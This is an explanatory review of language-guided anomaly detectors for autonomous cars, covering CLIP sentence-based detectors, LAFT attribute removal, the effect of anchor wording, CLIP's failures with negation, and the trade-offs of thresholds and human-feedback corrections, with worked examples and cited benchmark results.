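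The method is easier to update than detectors that need retraining. A car could store the CLIP embeddings of its normal images, encode the driver's new sentence once, and repeat the averaging and the fit. It could then show the driver how many recorded normal frames the detector would flag with the new wording, but not how many anomalies it would miss.

The list of similarities is also easier to read than an ordinary embedding. The driver names the concepts at the start, whereas in Choi and colleagues' method a program finds them and people name them afterwards. A display could therefore report that the frame matched "a road in thick fog" unusually well, though that number may not really measure fog. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined a CLIP safety score in simulated driving, which subtracts a frame's average similarity to danger captions from its average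 similarity to safe ones. They found that it mainly tracked resemblance to the scene that all the captions shared.

### The test in simulation

Mao and colleagues tested the detector in CARLA, with up to 20 self-driving vehicles moving through a simulated town. They recorded the normal images at noon in clear weather, then produced ten kinds of shift by changing the weather and the sun's position and by distorting the images. Half of the test images were normal and half were shifted.

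For comparison, they ran the same kind of detector on embeddings from ResNet-50, an image encoder trained on a large set of general photographs. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for ResNet and for three versions that used only sentences. "Normal sentences" describe ordinary driving and "anomalous sentences" describe unusual conditions.

| Shift | ResNet, no sentences | Normal sentences | Anomalous sentences | Anomalous sentences, double length |
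|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 66.64 | 63.96 | 63.06 | 67.14 |
| Snow | 78.30 | 83.46 | 68.74 | 88.27 |
| Night | 95.56 | 87.82 | 92.50 | 94.43 |
| Brightness | 66.62 | 90.31 | 82.66 | 76.43 |
| Fog | 82.01 | 66.22 | 79.34 | 69.17 |
| Contrast | 79.09 | 82.18 | 84.13 | 84.93 |
| Defocus | 95.76 | 65.23 | 91.11 | 88.54 |
| Gaussian distortion | 69.43 | 69.98 | 62.47 | 93.95 |
| Glass distortion | 95.76 | 64.58 | 82.17 | 77.78 |
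| Motion blur | 89.33 | 64.45 | 62.84 | 95.01 |
| Mean | 81.85 | 73.81 | 76.90 | 83.56 |

These scores look better than they are. A useless detector that flagged every image would find all the anomalies, and half of its alarms would be correct, because half of the test images were anomalous. Its F1 score would be:

F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

That is 66.7 on the table's scale. Normal sentences, the version closest to the driver's request for a clear and open road, score lower than this on five of the ten shifts (rain, fog, defocus, glass distortion and motion blur).

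A detector that scores below 66.7 may still be useful, since different mixtures of errors can produce the same F1. Suppose a detector catches 52 of 100 anomalies and raises false alarms on 10 of 100 normal images. Its F1 is about 64, yet most drivers would prefer it to an alarm that never stops. Mao and colleagues report only F1, so readers can't tell from their results whether a low-scoring detector is useful in this way or worthless.

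A 90% threshold should produce ten false alarms per hundred normal images. At that rate, even a detector that caught every anomaly would score only about 95, close to the best results in the table. The rate would be intolerable in a car. With a camera taking ten frames a second, the detector would raise about one false alarm every second on an ordinary road, unless it averaged several frames before responding.

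The version that uses anomalous sentences at double length has the highest mean, 83.56. The researchers do not explain how they lengthened the list, but they presumably used more sentences, because repeating the same numbers would leave every cosine similarity unchanged. This version beats ResNet by 1.7 points on average and scores higher on six of the ten shifts, but it does much worse on fog and glass distortion. It is also the only one of the 24 versions with sentences whose mean is higher than ResNet's. With so many versions compared on the same test images, one could score slightly higher than ResNet by luck.

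The comparison also lacks a control that uses CLIP's image encoder without any sentences. CLIP learned from far more data than ResNet did, so its image embeddings might detect the shifts well by themselves. Without that control, the experiment can't show how much of the result comes from the words.

Mao and colleagues partly blame the weak results in rain on using the same sentences for every shift, and they suggest writing different sets for different scenes. SelfOracle, which they also tested, scored 88.03 in rain without any sentences, although its mean over all ten shifts was only 73.67. Writing a set for rain would also require someone to expect rain. The anomalous sentences did better on average than the normal ones, but they too require someone to anticipate the anomalies. A driver can easily describe an ordinary road but can't describe in advance the unexpected anomalies for which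 a detector is most valuable.

### What drivers would make of it

The study had no human participants, so no driver wrote a sentence, looked at the similarities or responded to an alarm. The paper's claims about transparency, control and trust are therefore hopes, and the researchers word them that way in their introduction. The Safe Autonomous Systems laboratory was less careful in its announcement, *Language-enhanced OOD detection*, which presents the work as giving users of autonomous cars this ability.

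A study with drivers would have to test whether people can write sentences that improve the alarms, and whether they can predict how a change in wording will affect them. The sentence for the commuter who drives in fog suggests that predicting the effect would be difficult.

The group has since returned to detection without text. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drove a small physical car around an indoor track about 20 metres long. Their system predicts whether the car will stay on the track and lowers its confidence when the camera image looks unusual. The anomaly score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, much like SelfOracle's. It separated normal from disturbed driving with an average AUC of 83% across four kinds of disturbance (darkness, blur, faulty steering and throttle signals, and processing delays).

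The 2026 paper lists as future work a score from a vision-language model, meant to catch out-of-place objects that reconstruction error misses. A language model could then explain to an operator why confidence had fallen. The plans do not include letting users write the description of normal driving.

### Detectors without a reference set

Other researchers have used CLIP in a way that gives words more power. Their detectors compare a frame with sentences about hazards and sentences about safe roads, and calculate which group fits better. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, defines the score as:

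hazard score = (highest similarity to a hazard sentence) − (highest similarity to a safe sentence)

The hazard sentences include "a cyclist in the lane" and "road debris on the street", and the safe ones include "a clear lane ahead". A positive score counts as a hazard. The calculation uses no recorded images, so here the sentences define what is normal. A driver who moved "a cyclist in the lane" to the safe group would directly change how the detector classifies cyclists.

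In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on real driving videos. They used about 200 dashcam clips that contain unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road, and added ordinary footage until about half the frames were normal. They wrote pairs of hazard and safe sentences for seven types of hazard, plus a general pair for any hazard. For each pair, they chose the threshold that scored best on the labelled videos, so the scores are upper limits.

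Their main measure rewards a detector for raising the alarm at the right time and staying silent otherwise. For the hazardous periods, they divide the time that both the detector and the human annotators marked by the time that either marked. This gives an overlap p between 0 and 1. They calculate a similar overlap n for the normal periods, then combine the two:

score = 1 − √((1 − p)² + (1 − n)²) / √2

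Low visibility scored highest, at 0.765, followed by animals at 0.657. Road debris scored 0.451 and emergency scenes 0.318. Greer and colleagues suggest that CLIP loses small objects when it shrinks the image. It also processes one frame at a time, so it can't detect that lights are flashing.

When an alarm for any of the seven types counted, the system raised at least one in 96% of the hazard videos, but also in 66% of the normal ones. Requiring the general pair to agree with at least one type lowered these shares to 92% and 30%.

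The wording greatly affected the score. For roadworks, the pair "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" scored 0.564, while "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" scored 0.305. Most drivers would think the two pairs mean the same thing. The researchers could find the better pair because they had labelled videos for testing, which a driver would not have.

Richards examined a different weakness, how easily the verdict changes when the image gets worse. He took 2,000 real road photographs from Berkeley DeepDrive, applied seven kinds of damage at five strengths, and counted how often the verdict switched between hazard and safe. On average, it switched for 14.4% of the images. Motion blur changed the most verdicts, 24.2%, mostly from hazard to safe. Covering part of the image changed 17.8%, mostly from safe to hazard.

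Richards did not check the verdicts against labelled hazards, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. The fog result still illustrates how much the verdicts depend on what the sentences mention. Artificial fog changed 10.8% of the verdicts, but in almost equal numbers in each direction, so it did not consistently make scenes look more hazardous. None of Richards's sentences mentions visibility. Greer and colleagues did write sentences about low visibility, and it was their most successful category.

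The same idea can work with lidar as well as cameras. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to place objects detected by lidar in the embedding space of a vision-language model, where it can compare them with text. The paper reports competitive results for finding unfamiliar objects in nuScenes, the driving dataset that Gilpin also used.

### Instructions for models that write answers

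A larger vision-language model can follow a written definition instead of producing a similarity score for each sentence. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests OpenAI's GPT-4o as a fault monitor. The instructions define an observation as normal if it does not affect safety or compliance with traffic rules, and as an anomaly if it may create a risk or lead to a violation. In the accompanying examples, a car in a no-parking zone is normal and a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is an anomaly.

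A driver could understand and edit such a definition more easily than a list of CLIP sentences. It can also express relations that a similarity score handles poorly. For example, *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a fixed prompt to set expectations, such as that there are no unexpected objects where the car can drive and that traffic lights make sense for the junction. In both studies, though, the researchers wrote the text without involving end users.

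Different language models can reach different results from the same readable instructions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares four language models on written descriptions of driving scenes. For one scene, three models gave a confidence of between 5% and 10% that it was anomalous, while the fourth gave 90%. For another, all four gave between 85% and 95%. The study also found that vocabulary and the phrasing of the question strongly affected detection. These models were fairly small or old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may agree more often. A driver would still need to know that the same definition could produce different alarms after a software update replaced the model.

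Greer and colleagues also tried giving written instructions to a car's path planner. For each scene, they compared the planned path with the one the car had taken. After they removed about twenty scenes with extreme errors, the average error was 2.88 without an instruction. It fell to 2.73 with the most helpful wording for each scene, but averaged 2.93 over all wordings and reached 3.11 with the least helpful. The annotators wrote the instructions after seeing what the car did, which gave the planner information that a passenger speaking beforehand might not have. Even with that help, a typical instruction brought no improvement in these ordinary scenes. Instructions helped most clearly in the extreme cases, where they prevented some paths that left the road altogether.

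Whether a situation is anomalous can also depend on what the car does. Stopping is normal at a crossing full of pedestrians but strange on an empty motorway. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to predict the action that a scene requires before it is shown the outcome. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. On 235 artificially generated clips, the monitor classified 83.0% correctly and caught 77.3% of the anomalies. A model that judged the video in one step classified 74.5% correctly and caught 53.6% of the anomalies. The monitor also raised false alarms on more of the normal clips (12.0% versus 7.2%).

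For such a monitor, a driver would have to describe both a clear, bright and open road and how the car should behave on it.

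## Can a user tell a detector what to ignore, and do the words matter?

A commuter whose car raises an alarm in every morning fog could tell the detector to ignore the weather, without having to describe normal driving in full. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) presents LAFT, a method for carrying out such an instruction. Like the detector that Mao and colleagues tried in simulated traffic, LAFT relies on CLIP, but it uses the words to select which directions in an image's embedding should count.

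### How LAFT removes an attribute

Someone first writes sentences that name different values of the attribute. For weather, these might be "a road in fog", "a road in rain" and "a road in sunshine". CLIP's text encoder E turns each sentence t into an embedding, and the program subtracts the embeddings from one another in pairs:

Δv_ij = E(t_i) − E(t_j)

All the sentences mention a road, so the road largely cancels out and the difference mostly reflects the weather. To reduce the remaining noise from the phrasing, the program applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Yun and colleagues call these directions concept axes, c₁ to c_d, where d is the number of axes the program keeps.

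The program can then change the embedding v of any image in two ways. It can keep only the part that lies along the concept axes:

v′ = Σ (⟨v, c_k⟩ / ⟨c_k, c_k⟩) c_k

Or it can remove that part and keep the rest:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, c_k⟩ / ⟨c_k, c_k⟩) c_k

Here ⟨v, c_k⟩ is the dot product used in cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all d axes. The fraction measures how far the embedding extends along one axis.

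Finally, the program changes every image in the reference set in the same way and compares the new image with its 30 nearest neighbours in that set. The paper defines the anomaly score as the average cosine similarity to those neighbours. Subtracting that average from 1 gives a score that is higher for less normal images.

As in Mao and colleagues' method, the words change only the features the detector compares, and a car could apply a new instruction without retraining.

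### Keeping works better than ignoring

Yun and colleagues tested LAFT on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs that vary in bird type and background. The reference set contained only waterbirds in front of water, so a land bird or a land background could make a test image abnormal. The table shows how well the detector found each kind of anomaly, as an AUC in per cent.

| Instruction | Detecting land birds | Detecting land backgrounds |
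|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 68.0 |
| Keep the bird | 95.3 | 70.6 |
| Keep the background | 59.5 | 97.6 |
| Ignore the bird | 63.9 | 74.5 |
| Ignore the background | 84.8 | 52.7 |

When told to ignore the background, the detector could hardly tell land from water, but its ability to recognise land birds rose by only 2.5 points. Yun and colleagues point out that real photographs vary in many more ways than the two the labels record. Likewise, if a detector on the road were told to ignore the weather, the season, time of day and traffic could still raise the score.

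Keeping an attribute improved detection far more than ignoring one, but it would be a dangerous instruction in a car because it discards everything the user did not name. Keeping only the background reduced detection of land birds almost to guessing. A driver who told the detector to keep only vehicles and pedestrians might no longer get an alarm for a mattress in the lane. Ignoring an attribute is safer because it leaves unnamed attributes mostly intact.

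Telling the detector what to keep also lets through some of the attribute the user wants ignored. When told to keep only the bird, the detector found land backgrounds slightly better than it did with no instruction. This may be because the names of waterbirds also carry information about water.

LAFT did better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the normal group was blond people without glasses. Keeping hair colour raised the AUC for detecting other hair colours from 83.3 to 95.0, and keeping eyewear raised the AUC for detecting glasses from 83.0 to 98.1. At a threshold that caught 95% of the people with glasses, the share of people without glasses who were wrongly flagged fell from 47.7% to 5.9%.

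The user's sentences do not have to cover every anomaly, which is an advantage over methods that need a description of each hazard. On Waterbirds, sentences that named only the normal birds gave an AUC of 94.3 for land birds, compared with 95.9 for sentences that named exactly the birds in the test.

The number of axes is harder to choose. With the background ignored, the AUC for birds was 82.6 with 8 axes, 84.8 with 192, and 81.5 with 384, which is worse than giving no instruction. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find the best number without labelled anomalies, which a user would not have. The results above for ignoring the background and for CelebA match the best values from their trials on the test images, so they are upper limits. Using many axes also requires many sentences, because the differences between n embeddings can span at most n − 1 directions, so 192 axes need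 at least 193 sentences. A driver who named ten kinds of weather would need a program to phrase each in about twenty ways.

For small defects on factory products, the researchers added LAFT to WinCLIP, an existing detector based on CLIP. The improvement shrank as the number of normal reference images grew. On VisA, a collection of product photographs, LAFT raised the AUC from 75.5 to 80.6 with no reference images, but only from 88.2 to 88.3 with eight. InCTRL, a detector with extra layers trained on other products, scored 89.4 on VisA with eight. On MVTec, LAFT raised the AUC from 90.4 to 92.6 with no reference images and from 95.7 to 96.5 with eight.

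LAFT also made WinCLIP slightly worse at locating defects when reference images were available. Yun and colleagues suspect LAFT removes fine details that words capture poorly. A distant object on a road is one such detail. None of the experiments used road scenes, and the researchers wrote all the instructions themselves.

### One instruction can remove two alarms

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong even when the method works perfectly. Suppose a detector describes each frame by two numbers, (weather, obstacle). Normal driving lies at (0, 0), and the detector raises an alarm when a frame is more than 0.5 away from it. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, so for debris that fog has blurred it is:

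√(0.9² + 0.3²) = 0.95

| Frame | (weather, obstacle) | Distance at first | Distance with weather ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road in fog | (0.9, 0) | 0.90, alarm | 0, no alarm |
| Debris blurred by fog | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95, alarm | 0.30, no alarm |
| Debris in clear weather | (0, 0.8) | 0.80, alarm | 0.80, alarm |

The driver's instruction stopped the alarm on the empty road, as intended, but it also stopped a warranted alarm for debris in fog. Removing the weather number removes what fog itself adds to the score, but it can't restore the part of the obstacle that fog hides from the camera.

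The original alarm for the blurred debris was partly luck, because fog accounts for 0.81 of the squared distance of 0.90, or 90%, and the debris alone would not have triggered it. This detector, too, was right for the wrong reason, and the instruction exposes that weakness. The driver may not notice it in a quick trial on a sunny day, because debris in clear weather still raises an alarm.

Even the alarm on the empty road was warranted if the driving network cannot handle fog.

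### When training makes the words irrelevant

LAFT has no trained part that could adjust to the words. Many other CLIP-based detectors have an adapter, a small trained network that changes the image embeddings before the detector compares them with text. *Do Words Matter?* (Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues, ETH Zurich and University of St. Gallen, 2026) finds that the meaning of the text can become irrelevant in these detectors once the adapter has been trained.

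The detectors they study use two fixed text embeddings, or anchors. One, a_N, comes from descriptions of normal images, and the other, a_A, from descriptions of abnormal ones. The adapter turns each patch of an image into a list u of length 1. The detector then calculates how much closer the patch lies to the abnormal anchor:

s = τ ⟨u, a_A⟩ − τ ⟨u, a_N⟩ = τ ⟨u, a_A − a_N⟩

Here τ is a fixed multiplier. The two anchors affect the score only through their difference, which has a direction and a length.

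Suppose the difference between the two anchors points north. During training, the adapter learns to turn abnormal patches north and normal ones away from it. If the researchers replace the anchors with a random pair whose difference points east and train again, the adapter can learn to turn abnormal patches east instead. The angles between the patches and the difference then stay the same, and so do the scores. The meaning of the words could affect the scores only through the direction of the difference, and the adapter can learn to use any direction equally well.

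The adapter can't compensate for a change in the length of the difference, because its own output always has length 1. The length and the multiplier together form the effective scale:

λ = τ √(2 − 2ρ)

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the anchors. Descriptions of normal and abnormal images have very similar embeddings, and Basaran and colleagues use 0.986 as a typical value of ρ. With τ = 20, this gives a scale of about 3.3. Two perpendicular anchors have ρ = 0 and a scale of 28.3, more than eight times as large.

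They prove that two pairs of anchors with the same effective scale allow exactly the same set of anomaly maps. So for any adapter trained with real descriptions, another gives identical results with meaningless vectors of the same effective scale. The proof applies the same rotation to the anchors and the adapter's output, so it requires an adapter that can learn any rotation, which an ordinary final layer can do.

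The theorem describes which results are possible, but training might not reach them. The researchers therefore trained detectors on seven collections of medical images, using three image encoders. The table gives the average AUC on four of the collections, with 16 normal and 16 abnormal training images for each. The middle column shows the researchers' detector with CLIP's image encoder, and the last column shows MVFA, an existing medical detector.

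| Anchors | Researchers' detector | MVFA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| Descriptions of a different kind of scan | 96.1 | not tested |
| Random vectors, same scale | 96.3 | 93.9 |
| Perpendicular vectors, different scale | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| The same perpendicular vectors, scale restored | 96.3 | 94.5 |

Across all three encoders, the average gap between correct descriptions and meaningless vectors of the same scale was 0.16 to 0.26 percentage points, and neither was consistently better. When the scale was changed, the largest gap reached 11.8 points, and restoring the scale closed most of it without any text. In one test, a detector for brain scans performed equally well with descriptions of livers.

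Real words could even make detection worse. When one adapter served many kinds of factory product, the differences between normal and abnormal descriptions pointed in nearly the same direction for every product. Giving each product its own random direction instead raised the AUC from 86.2 to 91.8 on VisA and from 96.2 to 97.4 on MVTec. Basaran and colleagues suspect that the products had been competing for the same direction, but did not test this.

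### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the adapter can be retrained for each new pair of anchors. A driver who edits a description after buying the car would more likely have a frozen adapter, so the new words could change the scores, but not necessarily in line with their meaning. Basaran and colleagues separately tested a frozen adapter by training it on one medical image collection and using it on another. Switching to the correct description of the new images changed the average AUC by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while switching to a new random pair of anchors lowered it by 9.5 to 19.6 points. A frozen adapter therefore depends heavily on the coordinates it learned, and an accurate description adds little.

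The task in these experiments was always to separate disease from health, and the detector had already learned from the training images what to find. The results do not show what would happen if a user asked a frozen detector to look for something different. Each result is also an average of only three training runs, and a single text encoder processed all the descriptions.

The theorem does not cover LAFT or other methods without a trained adapter. In these methods the text directly determines the score, as Basaran and colleagues note, and there is no adapter that could learn to compensate. On Waterbirds, changing the instruction from "keep the bird" to "keep the background" almost reversed what the detector found, which an arbitrary direction could not have done.

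### "No pedestrians" and other difficult wordings

A detector that depends on the words also depends on how well CLIP processes them, and CLIP processes "no" especially badly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on matching photographs to the right description out of four. On one collection, it was right 82% of the time when the right description stated what the picture contained, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

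CLIP did worse than guessing because it responds to the objects a sentence mentions and largely ignores the word "not". Given an image of a dog, it may score "this image does not include a dog" higher than a true statement that there is no cat. A driver who described normal driving as "a road with no pedestrians" could therefore make frames with pedestrians look more normal, so "an empty road" would probably be safer.

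The likely cause is the training data. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that those captions often don't match their pictures. In the tests by Alhamoud and colleagues, larger versions of CLIP did no better, but further training on millions of negated captions helped. Their paper's abstract gives the gain in accuracy as 28%, while its introduction gives 40%. *Not Just What's There* warns that such training can damage what CLIP already does well. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation and uses it to improve CLIP's handling of "no" without further training.

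LAFT avoids part of the problem because its formula subtracts whatever the user names, so the user doesn't have to express "ignore" in words. Reference images can also define an absence better than a sentence can. In the CelebA test, where normal meant having no glasses, a method that used only descriptions of normal images had an AUC of 5.7, meaning it consistently rated people with glasses as more normal than people without them. CLIPN, a method with a text encoder trained to represent "no", did even worse, at 1.4 or less. Yun and colleagues don't explain these failures, but they are consistent with trouble handling negation.

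Ordinary rephrasing can also change the result. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses sentences to detect images that an attacker has manipulated. Two sentences worked well, but a third with a similar meaning did poorly at separating manipulated images from clean ones. *AA-CLIP* (2025) offers a possible reason why words such as "damaged" are unreliable. Descriptions of normal and defective objects are mixed together in CLIP's embedding space.

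Vision-language models that answer questions are sensitive to wording too. In *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked such a model about surveillance videos of crimes. Specific questions, such as whether there was fire or smoke, improved the AUC by up to 30% over asking whether there was any anomaly. Asking every specific question at once worked poorly, so the team condensed them into a short list, which included whether vehicles were colliding or losing control. A driver would therefore do better to ask about particular events, at least for anomalies that can be foreseen.

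Some researchers respond by replacing human-written prompts with learned ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Human-prompting* that a phrase such as "with a defect" ignores context, since a scratch looks different on a shiny surface than on a matte one. Their system learns its prompts from a few normal images and artificial defects. This may improve detection, but a driver can't read or edit a learned prompt because it is a list of numbers.

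### A test for real control

A text box gives users control only if changing the meaning of an instruction changes the alarms accordingly. High accuracy doesn't prove this, because Basaran and colleagues achieved high accuracy with meaningless vectors. To test for control, researchers have to keep the images fixed, change the instruction, and check which alarms appear and disappear.

In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of instructions affects three detectors in factory inspection: one that writes answers, one with a trained adapter and one that needs no training. They first shortened the instructions step by step. Removing the list of possible defects, or the statement that the object should be flawless, made little difference. The answer-writing detector's AUC fell substantially, from 97.4 to 82.6, only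 when they removed the object's name.

In a harder test, the researchers told the detectors to inspect one part of a product, such as the blue wire in a cable. When all the normal images were free of defects, the AUC reached 90.3. It fell to 66.3 when the researchers added images with defects in other parts, which they counted as normal because the instruction excluded those parts. The detectors had achieved the higher score by reacting to any visible damage, regardless of the instruction.

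The detector without training could not be restricted to one part until Samele and colleagues added a mask, which keeps an image patch only if it resembles the description of the requested part more than that of any other part. Even with the mask, results depended on the wording and were worse when parts overlapped, so a detector without a trained adapter can also fail to follow instructions. On photographs of electrical panels, where the detectors had to use both the type of defect and its location, the three AUCs were 71.2, 50.5 and 31.5.

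A similar test for a car could use four kinds of frame. If the detector follows instructions, its alarms should match this table:

| Frame | No instruction | "Ignore the weather" | "Ignore objects on the road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, empty road | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Fog, empty road | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Clear weather, debris | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Fog, debris | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

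Nobody should use the last instruction on a real road, but it helps show whether the words control the alarms. The test should also include rewordings. "Ignore the weather" and "disregard fog and rain" should produce the same alarms on these frames, whereas "a road with pedestrians" and "a road with no pedestrians" should produce different ones.

When it ignores the weather, the detector in the two-number example fails on debris in fog. A test that varied only one thing at a time would miss this failure, and real recordings of debris in fog are rare. A simulator such as CARLA can render the same debris with and without fog, so a manufacturer could use such pairs to check a driver's instruction before it takes effect.

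## Can a user correct a detector by example or by moving its threshold?

Drivers can also change what triggers an alarm without written instructions. They could raise the threshold, which makes the detector less sensitive to everything, or tell the car after an alarm that the scene was normal, so that the detector adds the scene to its reference set. Both methods are easier than writing an instruction, but they can also suppress alarms that the driver needs.

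### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose a detector checks the road once a second and each check is independent of the last. Its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal scenes and on 3 for hazards. For a threshold θ, the error rates are:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(θ)

miss rate = Φ(θ − 3)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. There are 3,600 checks in an hour, nearly all of normal road.

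| Threshold | False alarms per check | False alarms per hour | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.355 | 8.8% | 316 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 82 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5 | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes about 77 false alarms an hour, which the driver notices at once. The higher risk of missing a hazard isn't noticeable until one appears. If the car meets one hazard in 100 hours, the change prevents about 7,700 false alarms in that time and raises the chance of missing the hazard by about 34 percentage points. A driver who relies on experience will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

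A display could show the driver how many false alarms to expect at each setting but, as with SelfOracle, not how many misses.

Real checks aren't independent, because frames taken a second apart look alike. False alarms therefore come in clusters, and a hazard that stays in view gives the detector several related chances to catch it. This would change the hourly figures, but raising the threshold would still mean fewer false alarms and more misses. Reducing both requires scores that separate hazards from normal scenes more clearly. If the hazards in this example averaged 5 instead of 3, a threshold of 3 would miss only 2.3% of them, with the same five false alarms an hour.

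### Setting the threshold from an expert's labels

If people label enough inputs, a program can also estimate the misses and set the threshold itself. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) describe a way to do this with any anomaly score in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*. They note that engineers usually choose a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. On a standard set of image tests, such thresholds also accepted between 60% and 96% of out-of-distribution inputs.

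Their method starts with a threshold so strict that every input raises an alarm, and an expert labels each one as normal or OOD. As the threshold loosens, the expert continues to label every alarm, plus a random share p of the inputs that the detector accepts. These random checks are the only way to find OOD inputs that the detector misses. In the experiments p was 0.2, so each OOD input found by a random check counts five times, because it represents itself and, on average, four others that the expert didn't check.

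After each label, the program picks the loosest threshold θ that satisfies:

m(θ) + ψ ≤ α

Here m(θ) is the estimated share of OOD inputs that the threshold would accept, α is the highest share allowed, such as 5%, and ψ is a safety margin for the uncertainty of the estimate. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of OOD inputs found so far. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the true share stays below α at all times after the expert has found enough OOD inputs.

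The paper counts normal inputs as positives, so its "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepts. The guarantee therefore limits misses, not false alarms. The method keeps false alarms as low as that limit allows, but there can still be many if the scores separate normal and OOD inputs poorly. In the bell-curve example, a 5% limit on misses would put the threshold at 1.355 and raise false alarms from 82 an hour, which already annoyed the driver, to 316.

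The method also needs many anomalies before it can reduce the expert's work. In a simulation where a fifth of the inputs were OOD, the expert had to label about 1,770 inputs before the program found any safe threshold. With one OOD input in 40, the expert had to label about 14,170. Both totals include roughly 350 anomalies. If one check in 10,000 on the road showed an anomaly, the expert would have to label about 3.5 million inputs, which would take about 970 hours of driving to collect at one check a second.

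In the researchers' image tests, the method kept misses at or below 5% as long as the mixture of anomalies stayed the same. They replaced the cautious constants in their proof with smaller ones tuned by simulation, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the version they tested. When they switched to a different mixture halfway through, misses exceeded 5% until enough new labels had arrived. Using only the most recent labels shortened this period but made the threshold less precise.

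In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) present a successor that retrains the score as well as the threshold. When both methods started from the same score, the successor raised the share of normal images correctly accepted by more than 40% over adjusting the threshold alone. When the anomalies changed, it at first let more of them through, because it had become specialised to the old ones. Yamada and colleagues assume that every label is correct, and they leave changes such as noise and lower resolution to future work. Fog on a commuter's route is more like those changes than like the unfamiliar kinds of object in their tests.

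### Adding a cleared image to the reference set

The same threshold applies to every scene. Adding an example can be more selective, because it changes the scores only of inputs that resemble the example. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tested this on factory-inspection photographs from MVTec, using PatchCore, one of the detectors from the benchmark of simulated road scenes.

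PatchCore suits the purpose because its reference set is an explicit list, the memory bank. An encoder divides each image into a grid of 28 × 28 patches, or 784, and turns each patch into a list of 1,536 numbers. From all the patches in the normal training images, the bank keeps 1%, chosen to cover the variety of the rest. To score a new image x, the program measures how far each patch p lies from its nine nearest entries in the bank, averages those nine distances to get d₉(p), and takes the largest result:

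s(x) = max d₉(p)

A single strange patch is enough to raise an alarm. The threshold is the score that 90% of normal images stay below, and the program recalculates it after every correction.

When a reviewer labels a flagged image "normal", the simplest version of the method adds all 784 of the image's patches to the bank. Similar patches in later images then have close neighbours in the bank and get lower anomaly scores. The change requires no network retraining and takes effect as soon as the program has rebuilt the search index.

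Many of those patches only repeat what the bank already holds, so a novelty gate keeps them out. Before any corrections, the program measures the distance from each patch in a pool of normal images to its nearest entry in the bank and takes the median. It then adds a patch from a cleared image only if the patch is farther than this median from every entry in the bank. The gate admitted an average of 271 patches per correction for metal nuts, whose normal variation the bank covered poorly, and 65 for tiles, which the bank already covered well.

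Abbas and colleagues tested how far corrections could make up for a lack of training data. They built each bank from only ten normal images, which left 78 patches, and allowed up to 90 reviews. They measured accuracy on separate images the reviewer never saw and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the images. The table gives the AUC in per cent for six of the fifteen categories.

| Category | Ten images | After corrections | Full training set, no corrections | Reviews |
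|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 67.7 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 42 |
| Toothbrush | 73.2 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 12 |
| Zip | 75.0 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 44 |
| Pill | 57.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 | 77 |
| Screw | 46.7 | 67.1 | 87.0 | 90 |
| Capsule | 56.0 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 80 |

Twelve of the fifteen categories improved significantly and none became significantly worse. In the eleven categories where training on ten images had left a real gap to training on the full set, the corrections closed a median of 66% of that gap. For capsules, they closed (69.9 − 56.0) / (94.0 − 56.0), or 37%.

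A car would leave the factory with a large reference set, so the researchers' test on fully trained banks is closer to a driver's situation. In that test, adding all the patches clearly improved accuracy in four categories and significantly reduced it in four others. With the gate, the four gains remained and only one category, a metal grid, still lost accuracy. The categories that improved were those where the bank had lacked examples of normal variation. A driver's corrections may likewise help with local conditions the manufacturer never recorded, such as red road surfaces, and do little elsewhere.

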